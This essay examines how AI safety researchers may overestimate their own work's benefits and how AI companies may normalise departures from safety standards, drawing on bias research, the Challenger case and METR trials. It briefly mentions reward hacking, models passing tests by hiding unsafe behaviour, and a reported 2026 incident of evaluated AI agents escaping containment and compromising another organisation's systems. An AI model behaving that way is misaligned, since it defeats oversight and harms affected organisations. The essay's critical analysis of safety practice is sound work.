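# Normalisation of deviance and overestimating the benefits of one's own work in AI safety

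## The two failures and why they matter for AI safety

People who try to make a dangerous technology safer can misjudge their work through optimism about their own impact and through normalisation of deviance. Optimism about one's own impact is a systematic tendency to overestimate the benefits of one's work or underestimate its harms. Normalisation of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. People who work to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI), some of them inside the companies that build it, disagree about both.

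*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. The alignment team at OpenAI, an AI company, wanted its language model GPT-3 to do what people intend, so it had contractors rank the model's answers and rewarded the model for the kind they preferred. This also made the product better. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A team member who asks whether the work made the world safer has to weigh the improvement in following people's intentions against the effect of making a better product, and has a personal stake in the answer.

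### An error in an estimate and a standard that moves

Optimism about one's own impact is an error of estimation. A researcher can misjudge how much a project will lower the risk of disaster, or how much harm it will do. These errors would roughly cancel across the field if some researchers were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but vanity or a salary can bias estimates towards optimism. Choosing between projects can also introduce this bias, because someone who compares ten projects and picks the most promising will tend to pick one whose value they overestimated. This statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse.

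Normalisation of deviance is a change in an organisation's standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term while studying the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains that a first decision to accept a risk sets a standard, and once a success has followed, that decision becomes a precedent for the next. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but the supposed violations she examined complied with NASA's rules. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* describes in plain language a drift in which things once "not okay" slowly become "okay", while the people involved sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

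A standard can move a long way in small steps. Suppose an AI company refuses to release any model that gives dangerous answers to more than 1 in 1,000 test questions. A new model scores 1.2 in 1,000, the company makes an exception, and nothing bad follows. If each later model's rate is a fifth higher than the last one accepted, the company is accepting about 6 in 1,000 by the tenth exception. This can happen even if everyone reports the numbers correctly and nobody overrates their own work, because the mistake is comparing each result with the previous one instead of with the original limit. A researcher can also badly overrate a project while the company's limit stays the same.

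An investigator can find an inflated estimate by comparing the forecast with the result, and a drifting standard by comparing current practice with the organisation's original rule. At an AI company, that rule may be in a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Relaxing a limit in that policy is not deviance if the company does so because new tests show the danger is smaller, but a company that relaxes it because the last release went fine has mostly got used to the risk.

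Neither failure requires bad faith. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that competent and sincere people can take part in the drift. One cause they name is production pressure, where schedules, money or rivals push people to treat safety work as delay. The burden of proof gradually shifts under that pressure, until people who urge caution must show that something is unsafe.

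### How each failure feeds the other

People who overestimate the good they do can easily justify a first exception to a safety rule. Suppose a safety team wants to study its company's newest model and expects the study to do a great deal of good. Full testing would delay the model by two months, so the team agrees to skip part of it. The model comes out and no one sees any harm. The team can conclude that the skipped tests were unnecessary and that it weighed the risks and benefits correctly, so next time it will skip them with less argument.

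In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found the same reasoning in NASA's pre-flight reviews. Officials often argued that a risk could be accepted again because an earlier flight had survived it. Barkett and colleagues call the inference from "no disaster" to "safe" logically invalid. That is slightly too strong, because an uneventful release is some evidence of safety, though a short calculation shows that it is very weak.

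Suppose a company does not know whether the chance of a visible disaster at each release is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Ten releases will pass without disaster about 90% of the time at the higher risk and about 99% at the lower one. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.1, and a team that began with even odds should end at roughly 52 to 48 in favour of the lower risk. This assumes that the risk stays the same from one release to the next, which is doubtful if each model is more capable than the last.

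In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI safety, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, finds a similar pair of failures. He argues that individuals can easily find reasons why their research matters, because the future could go in many ways and they can dwell on the versions that suit them. Meanwhile, the group failed to stop the boundary between alignment research and capabilities research from gradually eroding. That boundary was never very sharp, and it was an informal understanding rather than a written rule like NASA's, so it is a looser example of a standard.

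### The AI safety community and its research

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, nonprofits and company staff whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the community's ideas to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated AI more intelligent than people as a possible threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this concern into a technical agenda. One problem it described was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Later research includes work on limiting the harm a system can do (AI control) and on understanding what happens inside a model (interpretability).

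Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) sets a demanding version of this goal, in which a very capable system's aims and behaviour stay acceptably compatible with human values even in the worst case and under deliberate attack. Navaie treats AI safety as the broader effort, which also includes company procedures and government standards. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more.

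The distinction works well for AI systems, since a model can be very capable and badly aligned. In an earlier essay, *Defining alignment research*, Ngo argues that it works much less well for research. Human feedback makes a model both more obedient and better at completing tasks. Scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check unaided, can catch misbehaviour, but it can also produce better training data for the next model. Interpretability methods let researchers inspect a model and perhaps also improve its performance. People who think alignment is very hard also tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, so they and their more hopeful colleagues disagree even about which effects are good. Ngo would rather classify research by its approach than by its effects. Work counts more as alignment research the more it focuses on worst-case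 behaviour and on understanding a model's internal reasoning instead of only its outputs.

Part of the overlap arises because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell or use. Fixing that problem therefore also makes the model easier to sell and use. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment difficulties may to some degree hold back capabilities directly, because people cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research.

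The need to get safety methods adopted adds to the overlap. Ouyang and colleagues call the performance a model loses when its developers align it an "alignment tax", and warn that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly advises designers of safety techniques to keep them easy to install and limit the loss of capability. The advice is sensible, because a method that no company uses protects nobody. But it steers safety researchers towards methods that barely reduce a product's performance or even improve it. A method that improves the product is a likely source of capabilities acceleration, where work meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful sooner.

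### Little effect, net harm and the ability to tell

Judging any of this requires estimating the work's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a safety test in March, and someone elsewhere would have found it in May. The researcher's counterfactual impact is two months' use of a better test. If the same research helps a company build a stronger model in March instead of May, the side effect is two months of acceleration.

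People are tempted to apply this reasoning to one side only, thinking "this would not exist without me" about the benefits of their work and "someone else would have done it anyway" about the harms. Ngo writes that AI companies in particular produced "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals", which helped people deceive themselves and others about why they did the work.

Arguments about whether safety work helps often confuse three questions: whether the work does little, whether it does net harm, and whether the people doing it can tell. Work that does little wastes money and talent but leaves the risk roughly where it was. Net-negative work does more harm than good, whatever its intention. Overestimating the benefit can hide either problem. Suppose a project's authors expect 10 units of benefit and 2 of harm, a net gain of 8. If the true benefit is 2, the project achieves nothing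 on balance. If the true benefit is 1, the project does net harm, even though its authors estimated the harm correctly.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his own work on human feedback at OpenAI and accepts this connection. He writes that if the whole approach to alignment could not succeed, that would be a powerful argument against the work, largely because most of the benefits would not be real. He thinks the approach can succeed. He also expects that safety research generally contributes little to AI progress by accident, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up. Their small number is a reasonable basis for a first guess but not for a conclusion about a particular case, since a few people sometimes remove the obstacle that was holding up everyone else. Christiano accepts that the details of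 a case can overturn the presumption.

Whether the authors can tell is a question about their judgement, and answering it doesn't settle the other two questions. A researcher with strong reasons to be biased may still be doing a lot of good. Ngo thinks that many alignment researchers fooled themselves, but he says he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he cannot reliably reason about consequences on that scale.

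People who distrust their own estimates can use a reference class, which is a set of similar past projects whose results help forecast a new one. They can also apply a corrective discount, which means deliberately lowering estimated benefits or raising estimated harms to offset a known bias. Both methods require some record of how earlier work turned out, and that record is limited in AI safety.

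### Why feedback is scarce

Engineers in older fields learn whether their safety measures work partly from the measures that fail. People working to prevent an AI catastrophe have had no such catastrophe to learn from. If a year passes without one, safety work may have prevented it, there may never have been much danger, or the danger may not have arrived yet, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which explanation is right.

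As Navaie points out, researchers cannot ethically test a system to failure when the failure could harm a whole civilisation, so they have to rely on sparse and indirect evidence. They also have to show that a system will not do certain things, and a high average score is weak evidence of that. If a model behaves well 99.9% of the time, its safety depends on what it does in the other 0.1%. Commercial aviation has a design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but alignment researchers lack the accident statistics and well-defined types of failure they would need to make such a target meaningful. An advanced model might also pass a test by hiding unsafe behaviour.

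Researchers do get other kinds of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues defended their work on existing models partly because it showed them clearly what worked and what did not. They acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Much of what they learned was about whether people liked a model's answers. A safety researcher at a company can find out within weeks whether a method pleases users, but may never find out whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe. It is easy to treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

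Colleagues could supply some of the missing feedback by checking one another's claims. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attack on its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, and one person did all the coding. Nine of the ten papers did, however, discuss their limitations or remaining risks in substance.

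Smaller accidents are informative too, but people have to interpret them. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. A company might treat such an event as proof that its containment standard had failed, or it might note that the damage was limited and carry on. Normalisation of deviance begins with the second response.

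The same shortage affects anyone trying to detect drift from outside. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence of drift exists only after the disaster. Departures of safety researchers and revisions to company policies fit their account, but they also fit an organisation that is learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also grant that the AI safety community is substantially more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. They think awareness is not enough while the structures that produce the drift remain in place, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

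## How people judge their own contributions

When outside feedback is scarce, people have to rely largely on their own judgement of whether their work helps. Psychologists have tested that kind of judgement by asking couples about housework, students about their theses and mock litigants about a lawsuit. On average people err in their own favour, but the size of the error depends heavily on the task, and on some tasks people err in the opposite direction.

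### Credit for shared work

In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples who was responsible for 20 household activities, such as making breakfast. Each spouse separately marked a point on a line running from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". If both had judged accurately, the shares they claimed would have added up to 100%. The average total exceeded 100% for 16 of the 20 activities, and 27 of the 37 couples claimed more than 100% overall.

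Ross and Sicoly thought spouses overestimated their own share mainly because of memory. Each spouse could give about eleven examples of their own contributions but only about eight of their partner's, and couples with a bigger gap in recall tended to overestimate more. Vanity doesn't explain the result well, because spouses also claimed too large a share of unflattering activities such as causing arguments.

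Other researchers have found overclaiming in student work groups and among co-authors of academic papers. But *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (Kruger and Savitsky, 2009) found that people claim too little responsibility for things they rarely do. They know that they contribute little, but don't allow enough for everyone else contributing little too.

If memory causes people to overestimate their contributions, a safety researcher would be expected to overestimate their share of a project's harms as well as its benefits. Explaining optimism about one's own impact also requires a reason why people treat good and bad effects differently.

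### One case file, two sides

Experimenters can isolate the effect of self-interest by giving people the same facts and different interests. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which David Messick and Keith Sentis told students that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what someone else should earn for ten. Students in the role of the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those in the role of the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Paying both workers at the same hourly rate would give $35.71. The first group was therefore close to equal hourly pay, while the second had moved some way towards equal total pay, and people can defend either principle.

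A series of experiments that began in the early 1990s used a more detailed case, taken from a real dispute in Texas. Two participants read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the plaintiff, a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant, who drove the car. Each said what settlement would be fair and guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, which was $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. In the first of these experiments, by George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), the plaintiffs' figure for a fair settlement was on average about $17,700 higher than the defendants'. The plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were also well above the defendants', even though participants earned a bonus for guessing accurately.

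People who started out more biased might simply have been more stubborn negotiators. To rule this out, the research team varied when participants learned their roles. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) explain that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. As the team expected, pairs failed to settle more often when they learned their roles before reading the file (28%) than when they learned them afterwards (6%). Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that people evaluate the information selectively.

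A researcher who joins a project before studying its risks is like a participant who knows their role before opening the file. The comparison is loose, because a researcher can keep learning for years, but it suggests that the order of joining and studying the risks matters.

Similar effects appear in other tasks. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that costly simulated strikes lasted longer when the two negotiators' ideas of fairness were more biased. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes work by Dan Simon and colleagues in which participants read the evidence in an assigned role and then gave their own verdicts. Their verdicts leaned towards that role, and their interpretation of the evidence shifted to support it.

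Babcock and two colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They paired off 98 business students and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $21,783 in the ordinary pairs and $4,676 in the others. Nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who had listed weaknesses. The experiment was small, and the margin of error on the $4,676 runs from below zero to about $16,600, so a fair amount of bias may have remained. The researchers also told participants that judges often disappoint people on their side, which might have led participants to lower their guesses.

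Babcock and colleagues report that simply telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment. Participants who learned of it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on the timing of roles. Knowing one's role first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis of the replication mostly favoured a model with no effect. They still considered the replication a success, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the effect they found. It seems fairer to say that the direction of the result is plausible but the original effect size was probably too large.

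Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers' predictions lean towards their own side, but also that lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer's confidence may therefore be a cause or a result of taking the case. Similarly, a safety researcher who works on interpretability and thinks it unusually valuable may have reached that view before choosing the job, and may have had good reasons for it.

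### Forecasting one's own progress

The best-known field evidence concerns the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still too short.

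In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while forecasting. Participants mostly imagined the steps of their plan and rarely mentioned how earlier projects had gone. When they did recall a missed deadline, they tended to blame an unusual outside event. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters made people connect their past experience to the current forecast. Reference-class forecasting also builds on the idea of using past projects to predict the current one.

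Observers forecasting how long somebody else would take drew more on past experience but overestimated the time. An outsider's estimate can therefore be wrong even without the insider's optimism.

Many researchers have found the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, in substantial projects, including software. It doesn't hold for all tasks, since people often overestimate the time they need for very short ones. It also concerns only duration, so a team that expects to finish a safety test in March and finishes in June may still be entirely right about how useful the test is.

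### How a wish shapes a conclusion

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) explains how people can reach the conclusions they want while trying to be fair. Kunda distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular answer. Suppose a researcher has spent two years on a method for monitoring AI systems and now asks whether it makes those systems safer. Because the researcher would like the answer to be yes, they first remember tests in which the method caught bad behaviour, along with general principles that make those tests seem important.

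Wanting a method to work also affects how hard a researcher checks each piece of evidence. A favourable result seems sound, so the researcher examines it only briefly. When a colleague reports that the method failed, the researcher looks for a bug in the colleague's setup, and may well find a real one because most setups have bugs. The researcher ends up with true facts and reasonable arguments that mostly favour the method.

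Kunda adds that people believe what they want only if they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to a neutral person. A researcher whose method had failed every test would probably have to admit it. Wishes have more influence where the evidence is thin or ambiguous, so they probably have a lot of influence on judgments about whether a project lowers the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Because the researcher does have reasons for the belief, the process feels objective.

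William Hart and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled studies of which information people choose to read. The odds of people choosing material that agreed with them were almost twice the odds of them choosing material that disagreed. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, told students to set their feelings aside while judging political arguments. The students with the strongest views and most knowledge still spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly finding fault with them.

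Wanting a claim to be false can also lead people to test it better. In *Motivated Reasoning and the Wason Selection Task*, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) asked people to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people get this puzzle wrong because they don't look for counterexamples. Roughly 15% chose correctly in the ordinary conditions, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die young.

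*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) found that correcting people's political beliefs almost never made them hold those beliefs more firmly, though psychologists had worried that it usually did. Reports that people who are good with numbers are the most biased have also replicated poorly, so it is safer to conclude only that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bias.

Andrew Little (2025), in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, raises a deeper objection to the theory. He proves that in many of these studies, someone who had no preferred conclusion but started with different beliefs would have behaved identically. For example, a person with good reason to think a method works should be suspicious of a single experiment in which it fails. The lawsuit experiments are less exposed to this objection because the experimenters assigned sides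 at random, so the two sides should have started with the same beliefs on average. The objection is serious for AI safety researchers, because they chose their side. When one of them dismisses a criticism, an outsider usually can't tell whether the researcher wants it to be wrong or has good prior reasons to doubt it.

### Seeing bias in other people

Participants in the lawsuit experiments who heard about the bias expected to find it only in their opponents, which is a common pattern. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked people how prone they were to various biases. People rated themselves as less biased than the average American, classmates in a seminar and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, the psychologists told people who had just rated themselves as better than average about the tendency to do so. Most insisted that their self-ratings had been accurate.

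Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people see more bias in others than in themselves because they use different evidence for each. They judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find sincere intentions and a feeling of having considered the facts. Looking inward doesn't reveal unconscious bias, so a researcher who asks "am I fooling myself?" and honestly finds no sign of it has learned very little.

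Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found the same gap between self and others in preregistered replications with larger samples, so this is one of the better-supported results. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), found that the gap was just as large among more intelligent people. Some people must be less biased than others, so believing this of oneself isn't always a mistake, but the studies show that the belief is far too common to be right for everyone who holds it.

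### Why side effects go unforeseen

A person can also misjudge their work by never considering one of its effects. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1936) asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody planned. One reason is that nobody can know everything that might follow from an action. Another is that people make errors, especially by assuming that whatever worked before will work again.

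Merton's most useful idea here is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone may want an action's intended result so much that they don't think about its other results. They need not be ignorant, since they could often have worked out the side effect if they had stopped to consider it. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wanted a model that did what people intended. A team in that position might concentrate on whether the model obeys and give little thought to what a more obedient model does for the company's sales or its rivals' plans. (Whether that team did so is a separate question.)

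Another cause is that people sometimes act because a basic value seems to require it, without considering the consequences. A further cause is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes, so that the predicted event never happens or happens differently.

Merton argues from historical examples, without measurements, so his essay doesn't show how often any of these causes operates. Buehler's recordings of people thinking aloud offer some indirect support, since those forecasters also focused on how they would reach their goal. If Merton is right, estimating the benefits more carefully won't solve the problem, because a researcher who leaves capabilities acceleration off the list of effects is in practice assuming that it is zero.

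### When people underrate themselves

People don't overrate themselves on everything. *Lake Wobegon Be Gone!* (Kruger, 1999) found that students ranked themselves above average at easy skills, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as juggling. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) explains how someone can be too confident and too modest at the same time.

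Suppose people expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is much harder than it looks and everyone scores 2. One participant senses that they struggled and guesses that they scored 3. They know less about how the others did, so they guess that the others scored 4. This participant has overestimated their own score and still wrongly believes that they did worse than everyone else.

Alignment research is similarly hard. A researcher may feel less capable than their colleagues and still overestimate how much their project reduces the risk. Ranking themselves low is therefore poor evidence that they have judged their project's impact accurately.

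Some successful people have impostor feelings, privately believing that they are less able than others think. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Dena Bravata and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 studies of 14,161 people. The share of participants with such feelings ranged from 9% to 82%, depending largely on the questionnaire and the cut-off. That range is too wide to show how common the feelings are, but they clearly exist among high achievers. They could lead a safety researcher to abandon useful work. They could also lead someone to exaggerate a project's importance to justify their place on it, though I know of no study that tests this.

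### From the laboratory to social impact

None of these experiments asked people to estimate how much good their work does for the world. The lawsuit had a known award and the theses had completion dates, so the experimenters could check the answers. Nobody has a figure for how much a given interpretability paper reduced the risk of catastrophe.

That difference could make the bias worse. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions only in settings with stable patterns, plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Unlike chess players, people forecasting the long-term effects of AI research have almost none of these. But the students in the lawsuit had half an hour and little reason to care about the truth beyond a small bonus. A researcher who has given up a better-paid career to reduce a risk has strong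 reasons both to find out whether the work helps and to believe that it does.

Evidence from closer settings is sparse. A consultant who had written a paid cost-effectiveness analysis of a medical device reread it about ten years later and found that almost every choice had slightly favoured the device. The consultant had felt objective at the time, and peer reviewers had noticed nothing because each choice was reasonable on its own. This is one person's recollection, but small biases like these can compound. If an estimate multiplies ten numbers and each is 7% too favourable, the result is almost twice what it should be.

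The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk among other problems, has reported a similar discrepancy over how much it influenced people's career changes. When Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned some of the people behind the top-rated changes, several gave the charity a significantly smaller role than it had estimated. Because these were top-rated cases, the optimizer's curse would produce some shortfall even without wishful thinking. People may also underrate the influence of advice on their own decisions, for the reasons Ross and Sicoly found.

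Together, the laboratory and field evidence is reason to be suspicious of people's estimates of their own impact, especially when they have a stake in the answer and nobody can check it. But we can't tell from studies of late theses and mock lawsuits whether a safety researcher's estimate is 10% too high or ten times too high.

### How AI safety researchers apply this to themselves

Members of the AI safety community have used this research to criticise their own field. A list of biases drafted in 2018 for a research agenda on existential safety was restricted to effects that had replicated well. It includes the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over outcomes, and escalation of commitment, in which they put more effort into a failing plan because they have already invested in it. Escalation of commitment could lead a team to keep trying to fix a powerful but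 hard-to-align system when a different design would be safer. The list also includes the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more as they become familiar, which could make developers too comfortable with a system they work on every day.

These biases mostly concern how developers judge an AI system, and only indirectly how safety researchers judge their own usefulness. Their direction isn't always clear either. Scope insensitivity, another item on the list, means that people's intuitions barely respond to the size of a problem, which can lead them to underestimate a catastrophe or overestimate a minor risk. The list's evidence for optimism about personal risks is also contested. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011) that the standard method, in which people compare themselves with an average peer, can make even unbiased people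 appear optimistic.

An alignment researcher who previously studied bias in intelligence analysis argues that modest biases compound because they enter at several stages: how people frame a question, which evidence they look for, how they weigh it and what they remember. The people they trust have gone through the same stages, so each bias enters twice. By the researcher's rough guesses, the combined biases of a scientist who selects evidence carefully multiply the odds they give a claim by about 2.9, or by 2.3 after allowing for biases that push in different directions. With the lower figure, a claim that deserves 50% confidence would get about 70%.

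The researcher stresses that these numbers are very uncertain, and the total depends mostly on the inputs with the least evidence. Without the guesses for framing and social influence, the same method raises 50% to only about 56%. The method also treats a 12% higher rating of some evidence as if it made the evidence 12% stronger, which no experiment has established. Biases compound if they mostly point the same way, but it is much less certain that they do so among people who argue with one another as much as AI safety researchers do.

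The same researcher warns that motivated reasoning can push people towards pessimism. Someone may be attached to a theory that predicts disaster, belong to a group that accepts it or take pride in facing a grim truth that others avoid. The way people frame the problem can also raise or lower their estimates of the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Nate Soares instead listed things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the risk above 90%. Both had thought hard about the subject, and neither framing is obviously biased.

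Researchers who are pessimistic about AI can also overestimate their own impact. Suppose a project would remove one hundredth of whatever risk exists. If the risk is 10%, the project lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, but a researcher who believes the risk is 40% will believe the project lowers it by 0.4 points, four times its actual effect. A researcher who thinks disaster is almost certain whatever anyone does may make the opposite mistake and dismiss a project that would have helped.

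## Forecast benefits, measured results and the effect of selection

Both forecasts and later measurements of benefits exist for government letters, gym programmes and programming tools, but not for projects meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. The forecasts were usually too high. Motivated reasoning may be part of the cause, but selection can produce the same error. People publish, fund and join whatever looks best, which tends to be work whose benefits were overestimated. This happens even when every estimate is honest and the errors average out to zero.

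### Behavioural programmes and medical treatments

A nudge is a small change in how officials or companies present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two of the largest American "nudge units", which test such changes for government agencies. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing, such as getting a vaccination, by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

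Much of this gap comes from selective publication of small trials. According to the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos, the typical journal trial had 484 people in each treatment group, while the units' trials had about 10,000. With only 484 people per group, an estimate must exceed roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge truly adds 1.4 points, a trial that small can reach significance only by overstating the effect about threefold. DellaVigna and Linos also estimated that trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be published as those with one. In their final paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which the small samples made worse. Most of the rest reflects differences between the nudges. For example, those in the journal studies more often involved meeting people in person.

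The working paper also reports people's forecasts of the units' average result. The median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. Nudge practitioners' median forecast was much closer, at 1.95 points, probably because they saw the results of their own trials, including the failures, while academics mostly knew the published ones. So people can judge their own line of work fairly accurately, at least where somebody measures every project and records the results.

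Predicting which project will do best is harder. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 53 programmes for getting members of a gym chain to exercise more, and reported the results in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). About 45% of the programmes significantly raised weekly visits during the four weeks they ran, by between 9% and 27%. Only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best, and pride of authorship can't explain their failure. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that a model in which no programme had any effect did at least as well as the forecasts of 90 practitioners.

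Medicine has a longer record. In *New Treatments Compared to Established Treatments in Randomized Trials* (2012), Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues found that new treatments outperformed established ones only slightly more than half the time. This suggests that years of work and a plausible theory are weak grounds for expecting a new treatment to be better. It doesn't prove that doctors are too optimistic, because medical ethics generally allows a randomised trial only when experts don't know which treatment is better, and a field that followed this rule would succeed about half the time.

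The result also depends on who measures it. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Betsy Wolf and colleagues (2020) compared evaluations of education programmes. Developers who ran or commissioned their own evaluations reported substantially larger benefits than independent evaluators did. Some developers may have slanted the analysis in their favour, but they may also have tested their programmes under better conditions or chosen outcomes closer to what the programmes taught.

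AI companies also evaluate themselves. In a May 2026 review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had supported its conclusions with a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately, as METR had seen in its own experiment.

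### METR's measurements of AI coding tools

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI programming tools, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

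The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use it. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly good, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how much AI helped, even on timed work they had just done.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. They predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively, so they were further off than the programmers. If all three groups shared a mistaken belief about the tool, that would explain their errors better than self-flattery would.

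The slowdown was measured among programmers using tools from early 2025 on large projects that they had known for five years on average. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models. Results already varied with the setting at that time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that Google engineers finished a complex task about 21% faster with the company's AI features, though with a wide margin of error.

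METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks selection probably made the measured time savings too small. People who expected AI to help a great deal were reluctant to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

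*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted large savings. If these estimates are right, the programmers' forecasts gave some indication of which tasks AI would speed up, even if the predicted savings were wrong.

Surveys give much higher figures. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimates of how much it had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and was confident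 that both had overstated the gain.

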